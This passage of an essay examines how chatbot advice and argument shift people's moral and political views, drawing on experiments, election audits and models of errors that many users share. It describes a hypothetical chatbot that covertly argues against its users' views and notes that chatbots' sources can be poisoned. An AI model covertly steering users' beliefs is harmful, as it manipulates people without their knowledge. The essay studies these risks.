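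One difference is that the traveller finds out at 9.14 whether the stranger was right, but Eleanor never finds out whether her friend was. Hills (2013) discusses several other explanations in *Moral Testimony*, including that relying on others in this way may damage a person's character. Her own account is that Eleanor lacks moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of it, give one in her own words, and draw the conclusion from the reason, including in similar cases. Eleanor got none of these abilities from her friend's answer. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* notes that Hills and Sarah McGrath also argue that acting on someone's word lacks moral worth, since Eleanor would be avoiding bacon because of what her friend said and not for the pig's sake.

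Others think this asks too much. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) argues that Eleanor's position may be less than ideal without being bad, and that she wouldn't understand any more if she ignored a reliable friend. The philosopher Paulina Sliwa points out that people often ask for moral advice because they have reason to doubt their own judgement. A manager who wants to promote his niece may ask a colleague whether that would be unfair, knowing he would like the answer to be no. If the colleague says it would be unfair and he can't see why, it is better to defer than to promote her.

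Both sides can be right about Eleanor. She may be sensible to stop buying meat while she thinks about it, even though she still hasn't earned her view.

### Eggs and venison

Suppose Dana and Owen both eat pork. A chatbot tells Dana that some farms keep sows in crates too narrow to turn around in, and argues that it is wrong to make an animal suffer that much for a small pleasure. Owen asks the chatbot whether eating meat is wrong, and it answers "yes". Both now say eating meat is wrong.

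Dana could repeat the chatbot's explanation, but that would only show that she remembers it. Hills's account suggests a harder test, which is whether a person can apply the reason to a case the conversation didn't cover. A changed moral view is earned to the extent that they can.

Researchers could ask about two such cases. Eggs from caged hens aren't meat, but Dana's reason applies to them. Venison from a wild deer that a hunter killed with one shot is meat, but nobody ever kept the deer in a crate. The researchers would give everyone the facts about both and then compare how far their judgements had moved:

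transfer = change in disapproval of the eggs − change in disapproval of the venison

If Dana's disapproval rises by 20 points for the eggs and 2 for the venison, she scores 18. Owen has learned only that meat is wrong, so his disapproval might rise by 20 points for the venison and not at all for the eggs, and he would score −20. If someone came away feeling stricter about food in general, their disapproval might rise by 10 points for both, and they would score 0.

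Dana might score low because she has a separate objection to hunting, so a low score wouldn't prove that she had deferred. She could also score high with a bad reason, since someone who learned a cruel principle from a chatbot could apply it perfectly. That person would have earned a bad moral view, just as people can earn a false belief.

### Advice about trolleys and laptops

Most experiments on AI moral advice don't use new cases, but several are relevant to whether reasons or recommendations change people's minds. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT in various ways, two weeks after its release in 2022, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

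They then showed Americans one of these answers alongside a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "switch" version, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger in front of it. People found the sacrifice more acceptable after reading advice in favour of it, whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a human moral adviser. In the bridge version, the advice reversed the majority view.

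The analysis covers only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. They probably paid more attention to the advice than the others did, so its effect on an average reader may be smaller. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, also found that ChatGPT's advice had much the same effect as an expert's, though not on every decision. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 32% of participants in the switch version and 37% in the bridge version reversed their judgement after reading a model's counterarguments.

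People were also bad at noticing the influence. Of the participants Krügel and colleagues analysed, 80% said they would have made the same judgement without advice, yet the judgements participants said they would have made still differed according to the advice they had read. So asking people why they changed their minds, which had some value in the debunking experiments, may fail for moral views because many people won't know that their views changed.

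Readers might have been responding to the arguments ChatGPT gave. The same team tested this in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), later published as *Justification optional*. Their 1,269 participants read advice for or against pushing the stranger, from ChatGPT or a moral adviser, with or without an argument. Including an argument did not make participants more willing to accept the advice, whichever adviser they thought it came from. The researchers suggest that advice may offer people an easy way out of a dilemma.

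Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found something similar with everyday choices. In one, a person has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then discovers that it would sell for $300 online. The 663 British participants rated what the person should do on a 100-point scale from selfish to unselfish. An AI then recommended the selfish option. One group also got sensible reasons, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. A second group got only the recommendation and a neutral summary of the situation. A third got absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated.

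The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. The sensible reasons made no statistically significant difference, and the absurd ones moved people about 7 points the other way. The AI's past performance didn't seem to affect how far its advice moved people. In an earlier experiment, some participants first saw the same AI give ridiculous advice, such as daily interpretive dance to deal with lazy teammates. They trusted it less than other participants did, but its next piece of sensible advice moved them about as far. Landes and colleagues think that people check whether moral advice looks good enough and, if it does, defer to it.

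This is a problem for the hopeful view. In *Just the facts*, removing the evidence from a debunking dialogue made it much less persuasive, whereas removing the argument from moral advice made no detectable difference. If the reasons don't make the advice more persuasive, people who read them are in the same position as Owen, even if they could recite them.

The sensible reasons may still have added something. Landes and colleagues' figures imply a shift of about 10 points with the reasons and 7 without. The difference could be chance, but the experiment was too small to detect a gap of that size reliably. The reasons also told people little they didn't know. Anyone who has read the laptop dilemma can see that $300 is more than $200, whereas few people know how much strength steel loses at 1,100°F. A bare recommendation might also prompt people to think of their own reasons, as the street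 epistemologist's questions did. Asking participants about other promises afterwards would help distinguish those who had found a reason from those who had just followed the advice.

### Students who studied meat

Four sentences of advice are weak evidence of what an hour of discussion would do. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Both groups read an article, could watch a video, and had a 50-minute discussion with a teaching assistant. UC Riverside (2020) reports that afterwards 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that it is unethical to eat the meat of factory-farmed animals, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity.

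The researchers also had records of what students bought on their meal plans. Among those who had studied the ethics of eating meat, meat's share of spending fell from 52% to 45%. According to an early account in Daily Nous, *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*, these students showed no sign of returning to old habits in the two months of data. Purchases are better evidence than survey answers because students are unlikely to choose their food to please a researcher. Buying habits are also harder to change than a single decision about a £1 bonus, which the charity experiment with Claude measured.

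In a follow-up study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) had 730 students read and discuss an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels. Half of them also watched a video with footage from factory farms. Faunalytics reports that students thought worse of factory farming afterwards, pledged to eat more plant-based food, and bought food in the dining halls in line with that pledge.

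So teaching that includes moral argument can change what people do, but it is less clear that the argument caused the change. Schwitzgebel had predicted no effect. In Scientific American's *Ethics Lesson May Hold outside the Classroom*, he suggests that the video may have had an emotional impact and that rational argument probably had the least effect. Cokelet and Singer think the argument may have mattered more. A student who had simply adopted her teaching assistant's view would also have bought fewer burgers. To apply the new-case test, researchers would need to know whether she had become less willing to buy eggs from caged hens.

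### Chatbots that argue from a principle

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a test with AI. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o and judged each dilemma afterwards. One version argued from deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. The other argued from utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that does the most good overall.

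In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would do a lot of good, and in the other half it would do little. Comparing a person's answers to the two halves gives separate scores for concern about consequences (*U*) and refusal to do harm whatever the consequences (*D*):

*U* = share of low-benefit harms rejected − share of high-benefit harms rejected

*D* = share of high-benefit harms rejected ÷ (1 − *U*)

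Someone who rejects 90% of the low-benefit harms and 50% of the high-benefit ones has a *U* of 0.4 and a *D* of 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83. If a chatbot persuades her to reject 70% of the high-benefit harms instead of 50%, her *U* drops to 0.2 and her *D* rises to about 0.88.

In the first study, with 124 people, each chatbot raised the score for its own principle, and two weeks later both scores were still higher than at the start. Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. But the later survey used the same 20 dilemmas, so participants may have remembered what they had decided about each one.

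In the second study, 274 Americans then gave their views on 11 policies that the chatbots had never discussed. People who had talked to the deontological chatbot had higher *D* scores than a control group who had judged the dilemmas alone. Higher *D* scores went with less support for nearly every policy. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random but not the *D* scores, so some of the link between scores and policy support may have other causes.

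If the chatbot did affect views on the policies, it isn't clear that people were applying its reasons. The policies included harsher interrogation of terrorists, mandatory vaccination, legal abortion and restrictions on owning guns. A rule against harming people counts against harsh interrogation, but it is much harder to derive opposition to gun restrictions from it. Lyu and colleagues had predicted that people with stronger deontological leanings would oppose all the policies, to avoid the moral risk of endorsing any change. That looks as if people would be opposing policies without checking whether the principle applied to each one. A defender could reply that gun restrictions break a different rule, such as respect for individual rights, in which case people may have been applying the principle more intelligently than it seems.

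The utilitarian chatbot made people more concerned about consequences, but that increased concern had no detectable effect on their policy views. This makes some sense, because someone can become convinced that only consequences matter without knowing what the consequences of mandatory vaccination would be.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 53 people rated the seriousness of wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. On half of the wrongs they discussed, a chatbot argued against each person's first rating, for leniency if it was high and strictness if it was low. Ratings moved in both directions, and the changes were still present two weeks later for the same scenarios. Views on how severely to punish the wrongdoer changed much less consistently. Punishment is a separate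 question, but someone who had really come to see favouritism as a more serious wrong might be expected to want a somewhat heavier penalty for it.

### Whether people should be able to sell a kidney

Most moral disputes that people bring to a chatbot also depend on facts. In *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a thesis from the University of Waterloo, a GPT-3.5 chatbot argued about legal markets in kidneys. A simple case for such markets has four premises:

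| Premise | Kind | What could change Dana's mind about it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal sales would save many patients' lives | Factual | Waiting times in Iran, which allows payment |
| Giving up a kidney is fairly safe | Factual | Medical records of past donors |
| It is acceptable to pay someone who sells only because she is poor | Value | Comparison with dangerous jobs that poor people take |
| Saving lives matters more than keeping body parts off the market | Value | Thinking about what else money shouldn't buy |

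A model that sticks to evidence can change how confident Dana is in the factual premises. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that both of them are true, and a 40% chance that both value premises are right. If she treats these as independent and the case needs all four, her confidence in it should be:

0.5 × 0.4 = 20%

If the chatbot's figures raise her confidence in the facts to 90%, her confidence in the moral conclusion rises to 36%. Even if she became certain of the facts, it couldn't exceed 40%. Someone who is sure that buying body parts is wrong wouldn't change their mind at all, however good the evidence about waiting lists.

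In a survey, Dana's 16-point rise would look like a change in her moral view, although her values haven't changed. The same may be true of many shifts in the policy experiments, where the most effective prompt asked for facts and evidence. Those results are therefore weak evidence on whether a model can change people's values. The line between the two kinds of premise isn't sharp, since calling a sale "exploitation" both describes the seller's situation and condemns it, but distinguishing them helps show where statistics stop being relevant, however many there are.

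Chatbots can also argue about values. The Waterloo thesis compared utilitarian, deontological, emotional and narrative arguments. All four shifted attitudes at first, and most of the changes were still present a week later. The view that users take arguments on trust is weaker here than it was for steel. If a chatbot asks Dana why a poor man may risk his life on a fishing boat for money but may not sell a kidney, she doesn't need to look anything up to understand the comparison. She can object that the fisherman doesn't sell part of himself, and decide whether that difference matters. She is closer to the student with the proof than to someone who has just read an engineering figure.

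Dana may therefore find it easier to earn a value premise than a factual one from a chatbot, but the laptop experiment suggests that many people don't take the opportunity.

### No fact-checker for values

Instructing GPT-4o to be truthful weakened its case for conspiracy theories, and the same instruction would stop a model from inventing figures about kidney waiting lists. But it wouldn't settle whether the model should argue that paying a poor donor exploits her or that forbidding the sale insults her, because a fact-checker can't mark either claim true or false. A model can also switch sides without lying, as ChatGPT did when it argued both for and against sacrificing one person to save five.

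The side a model takes may depend on which version someone uses. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. A developer who noticed such a change couldn't look up which advice was correct, and would have to decide which was better or whether to give any.

Krügel and colleagues would prefer chatbots to decline to take a moral stance or, ideally, to give arguments on both sides. They admit that a model may fail to detect a moral question when it comes up in ordinary life. Presenting both sides also requires the developer to make a moral judgement about which questions have two sides worth presenting. Few people would want a balanced discussion of whether slavery was wrong, but many would want one about the ethics of kidney transplants.

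Another proposal uses deliberative polling, in which a sample of citizens give their opinions on an issue, read balanced material, discuss the issue, and then give their opinions again. In Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, the researchers behind the DeliberationBench benchmark propose judging a model's influence by how closely it resembles the influence of such deliberation. This gives a standard for questions that fact-checking can't settle, though the citizens may be mistaken too. Because the standard compares the opinions people end up with, a model could also do well by telling everyone the conclusion the citizens had reached.

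That model would fail the new-case test, because people who had learned only the conclusion would struggle with the next question. Researchers could use the test without agreeing on whether kidney sales are right, since they would be checking whether people can use the reason they were given. But a model that taught millions of people to apply the same one-sided principle would pass.

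## Whether the effect appears in ordinary use, and what shared errors would do

Researchers paid most people in these experiments to talk to a chatbot about a subject the researchers had chosen or asked them to name. In ordinary use, someone might ask a chatbot for help with recipes and work emails all week and bring up politics only once, and nobody may have instructed the model to change her mind. Large effects in experiments could therefore mean little in ordinary life. But chatbots have so many users that even a small effect, or an unintended mistake, could matter a good deal.

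### Hidden and open persuasion

To get closer to ordinary use, researchers could give people a chatbot for eight weeks to use however they liked. One group would have an unmodified chatbot. Another would have one that covertly argued against their view on a topic whenever the topic came up. A third would have a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the covert chatbot moved people by 1 point on a 100-point scale and the open conversation moved them by 10. This gap might reflect differences in exposure, so it would be weaker support for the hopeful view than it seems. If chatbots mainly worked by getting around people's judgement, we would expect hidden persuasion to do at least as well as open persuasion, but only with similar exposure. The covert chatbot could argue only when the user raised the topic, while the open one would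 have a whole conversation about it. If only one covert user in ten had the equivalent of a full persuasive conversation, the averages could differ tenfold even if the two chatbots were equally persuasive per conversation. The effect of arguments from the second week might also fade by the eighth, as most of the shift in the policy experiments did within a month.

To isolate the effect of disclosure, researchers have to give two groups the same conversation and tell only one of them what the chatbot is trying to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports such a test with 1,500 people in Britain. The chatbot used the most persuasive prompt from the British policy experiments and was not told which disclosure each person had seen. Disclosing its persuasive intent made it less persuasive. *Just the facts* had found no detectable weakening, but its estimate ranged from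 6.1 points weaker to 2.5 points stronger, so the two results don't conflict.

Openness therefore probably weakens persuasion, but much of the effect can remain. In *Just the facts*, belief still fell by 9.1 points among people who knew that the AI would try to persuade them. People can agree to hear an argument, know its purpose, and still change their minds, which fits the hopeful view. But this also suggests that a company or campaign can influence people without hiding anything, as long as they sit through a conversation on a subject it chooses.

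### Most people don't text back

Simon accepts that chatbots persuade people in experiments, but says getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects such difficulties to limit how much good or harm AI persuasion can do.

The American midterm campaigns of 2026 illustrate his point. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that text voters for candidates. One Democratic firm, Vector Political, says it sent over 3 million messages and had over 35,000 conversations, or a little over one per 100 messages. Ace Parsi, a candidate in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people talked with the chatbot. In the Canadian election experiment, a model supporting Carney raised his share of stated votes by 5 percentage points. If Parsi's chatbot did as well with all 400, it would gain him about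 20 votes.

The people who reply may be unusually easy to persuade, or may already agree. Vector says 10% to 20% of them stay for at least an hour. The firm trained its chatbot in deep canvassing, which did poorly in the British experiments. Those experiments didn't test whether deep canvassing keeps people talking for longer, which may matter more to a campaign, because voters can stop replying at any time.

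Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. With a million dollars, a campaign would persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. The saving is useful, but much smaller than one would expect from the cost of generating text.

The paper behind that estimate, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), also compared chatbots with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds and found no consistent evidence that the chatbots were more persuasive. Rand, by contrast, told Marketplace in *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that the conversations in his team's election study had perhaps three to four times the effect of a standard political advertisement. The difference may be partly due to length.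 In the comparison with videos, the chatbot wrote 281 words in the median conversation, fewer than in a single reply by the AI that beat the champion debaters. Persuading voters may take longer conversations than most of them are willing to have with a chatbot.

When people do take the time to talk with an AI, the conversation can affect their actions as well as their survey answers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, by over 10 percentage points. The researchers tested several models and styles of persuasion, and the ones that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Giving people information had a relatively larger effect on their attitudes than on their behaviour. How much people learned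 was also strongly linked to changes in attitude, but not to changes in behaviour.

This casts doubt on the hope that people act on the reasons they have weighed. Some may sign because a pleasant conversation ended with a request. It also means a survey of attitudes could miss an influence on what people do.

### People who ask first

An obvious reply to Simon is that people now take their questions to chatbots without a campaign texting them first. According to figures cited by Jones and colleagues, over 700 million people use ChatGPT every week, and most of their messages ask for information or practical guidance. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from a research centre at Princeton, reports that between 8% and 40% of US adults have used AI for information about elections, depending on how pollsters ask. AI summaries in search results also reach people who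 never open a chatbot, and 65% of Americans say they see these summaries at least sometimes.

These people give the attention that Simon says is scarce, but usually for some other purpose. Someone who asks where two candidates stand on housing wants a description, and may stop reading if the answer turns into an argument.

Another reply is that slow changes are hard to detect. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, notes that how influence builds up in routine use remains unclear, since beliefs may shift gradually over many exchanges. Suppose people's ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 25 points. Researchers would need roughly 9,800 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference between them, or about 3,500 in each if they could adjust for a very good measure of everyone's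 starting views.

Whether small shifts add up depends on how fast they fade. If users moved by another point every eight weeks and lost none of it, they would move about 6.5 points in a year. If each shift faded by 60% a month, as in the earlier illustration for policy attitudes, the total would never pass about 1.2 points.

The overall effect also depends on the direction of the shifts. A chatbot that argued against whatever each person believed would move people on opposite sides towards each other, while one with a political lean would move everyone the same way. Among 10 million users, a change of one percentage point is 100,000 people, which could decide a close election. But a shift too small to detect looks the same as no shift, so the difficulty of measuring slow influence is a reason to run larger studies and isn't evidence that the influence exists.

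### Errors that nobody asked for

The 2026 midterms also show what a chatbot tells people when no campaign is instructing it. In the last days before the vote, the Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races. A browser extension sent political questions through each person's own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

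With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect. The shift seems to have come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or in the sources cited. When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers.

The researchers repeated the audit about a week after the election. ChatGPT named a candidate who better matched the user's priorities in 34 of 616 answers, and most of those favoured Democrats, according to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026). Before the vote, 78% of its answers to such questions had cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information, but none did afterwards. The researchers had also changed the question from whom to vote for to whom the user should have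 voted for, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a user who had checked ChatGPT's answers in October would have had a poor guide to its answers in November, which makes a track record harder to rely on.

Both audits are preliminary, and they measure slant rather than error. A balanced answer can still give the wrong date for the election. Marketplace describes plainer mistakes. In Scotland, a chatbot invented a candidate and gave a voter the wrong district for their address. In Denver, chatbots didn't recognise a race for the board of the local transit authority. These examples show that chatbots make errors without being asked to, but they don't show how often.

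In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five popular chatbots deliberately difficult questions about health subjects prone to misinformation (HealthDay, 2026). Two experts judged 49.6% of the answers problematic, including the 19.6% of all answers they judged highly problematic. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. Those systems are now well out of date, and most people's questions are easier, so the figure is a poor guide to typical answers in late 2026.

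No single error rate would cover ordinary use, because a chatbot's overall accuracy depends on which questions people ask. It may be right about nearly every capital city and wrong about a third of local elections. A useful audit would take a random sample of real questions, have specialists check the answers, and weight a mistake about a drug dose more heavily than one about a film. It would also record whether different users received the same mistake, because that affects how much harm the mistake can do.

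### A thousand advisers or one

Suppose a thousand people each consult a different adviser, and each adviser is wrong on 10% of questions, independently of the others. On any one question, about 900 people will get the right answer, and the number will nearly always be between 870 and 930.

Now suppose all thousand people consult the same adviser, who is also wrong on 10% of questions. They are all right together on nine questions out of ten and all wrong together on the tenth. The average number of people who get a question right is still 900, and each person is right as often as before. The earlier calculation of how accurate a model must be to do more good than harm would therefore give the same result in both cases.

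The two cases differ in what happens after someone receives a wrong answer. In the first case, a woman who has been told something false and asks three friends has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.1³) of finding at least one who was told the truth. If all thousand people met, a large majority would favor the right answer. In the second case, everyone is given the same wrong answer to the tenth question, so her friends agree with her and nobody objects.

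Errors don't have to be identical for this to matter. With *n* advisers who are each right with probability *p*, and a correlation of *ρ* between any two advisers' errors, the number of people rightly advised varies from question to question by:

standard deviation = √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*))

If a thousand people each consult a different adviser who is right 90% of the time, the number who get a wrong answer varies from question to question. The standard deviation is about 9 people if the advisers' errors are independent and 300 if they are identical. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it from 9 to 95. So a thousand chatbots trained partly on the same text could give hundreds of people the wrong answer to some questions, even though any two of the chatbots would usually make different mistakes.

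Not everyone will use the same chatbot. Suppose 20% of people avoid it and are right 70% of the time by their own methods. On the tenth question, which the chatbot gets wrong, 14% of the population would have the right answer. But these people would also have been wrong on about three of the other nine, where the chatbot was right. So the chatbot's users would have good reason to ignore them on the tenth question, even though they should listen.

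ChatGPT doesn't always give users the same answer either. In the Princeton audit before the election, two answers to the same question about local election news differed by at least a point on the seven-point scale 24% of the time, even with the same memory setting. With memory on for one answer and off for the other, this rose to 38%. Variation in emphasis exposes users to different considerations, but it may not help with a falsehood the model has learned, which could appear in every version.

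The advantage of a shared adviser is that a single correction can reach everyone. Over ten questions, the thousand separate advisers produce about 1,000 mistaken beliefs, scattered across people and subjects. If nobody notices them for a year, each lasts a year. The shared adviser also produces about 1,000, but all on one question. If a newspaper exposes the mistake after a month, the company fixes it, and users hear about it, each lasts only a month. Sharing could then do much less harm. The outcome depends on how quickly someone finds the mistake and whether people act on it before then, as when voters given the wrong polling date miss the election before the correction arrives.

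Marketplace reports one such correction, in which the Denver candidate posted profiles of himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, a website about elections, so that chatbots would learn that the race existed. One person's effort could improve the answers that every voter in the district received. Campaign consultants likewise advise candidates to make sure they appear on Wikipedia and Reddit. A dishonest person may also be able to use such sources to corrupt the answers everyone receives.

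### Finding the fault in a stated argument

Many more people can catch a shared adviser's mistakes if it gives its reasons, because an argument breaks a conclusion into parts that people from different fields can check. When it gives only verdicts, the people best placed to notice a mistake are those who already know the right answer. Suppose the chatbot that misled Dana tells a million users that steel keeps 90% of its strength in fires like those in the towers. A materials scientist who has never read about the towers can tell that this is wrong. If the chatbot had said only that explosives brought the towers down, she couldn't have known from her expertise whether to object.

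With enough users, it hardly matters that most of them can't spot the false figure. If one in 10,000 could, that would be about 100 of the million. This partly answers the view that users take arguments on trust. Dana can't check the figure herself, but much like a reader of an encyclopedia, she has some reason to believe it if she knows that many specialists have read the same argument and could have objected publicly but didn't.

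This works only if the specialists see the argument. Every reader of a newspaper sees the same false claim, but chatbot conversations are private, and the model may give each user a different argument. A scientist who asks about the towers in technical language may get a careful answer, while Dana gets the faulty one.

Someone who finds the mistake then has to publish it, and users have to believe her over the chatbot. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, people relied on AI advisers 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time. An accurate record also increased the AI's persuasiveness more than the humans'. The human advisers were other participants, so people might rely more on an engineer with a name and a reputation. Public corrections could also give people feedback they otherwise lack. When participants learned the right answers after each conversation, they relied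 on consistently accurate models 67% of the time and on consistently wrong ones 21% of the time.

Reasons can also make a shared mistake look better supported than it is. Suppose a chatbot tells Dana about a city where homelessness fell after a rent cap, and this should move her from even odds that caps help to 4 to 1, or 80%. If a friend then tells her about a second city where an independent study found an equally strong result, her odds should rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the friend heard about the first city from the same chatbot and just tells the story differently, Dana has learned nothing new and should stay at 80%. If he had said only "the chatbot says caps work", Dana would have noticed that they shared a source. But because he has weighed the reason himself, he can give it as his own, which makes the shared source harder to see.

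Omissions are the hardest mistakes for outsiders to correct. Tom Carroll, whose company Convos.ai runs campaign chatbots, told CBS News that each one discusses only material the campaign has supplied. This may prevent many invented claims, but it also keeps out whatever the campaign would prefer voters not to hear. A specialist checking the chatbot's answers for false statements might find none. Companies could help by publishing the arguments their chatbots give most often on disputed questions, so that critics could see what was missing without having to discover it in their own conversations.
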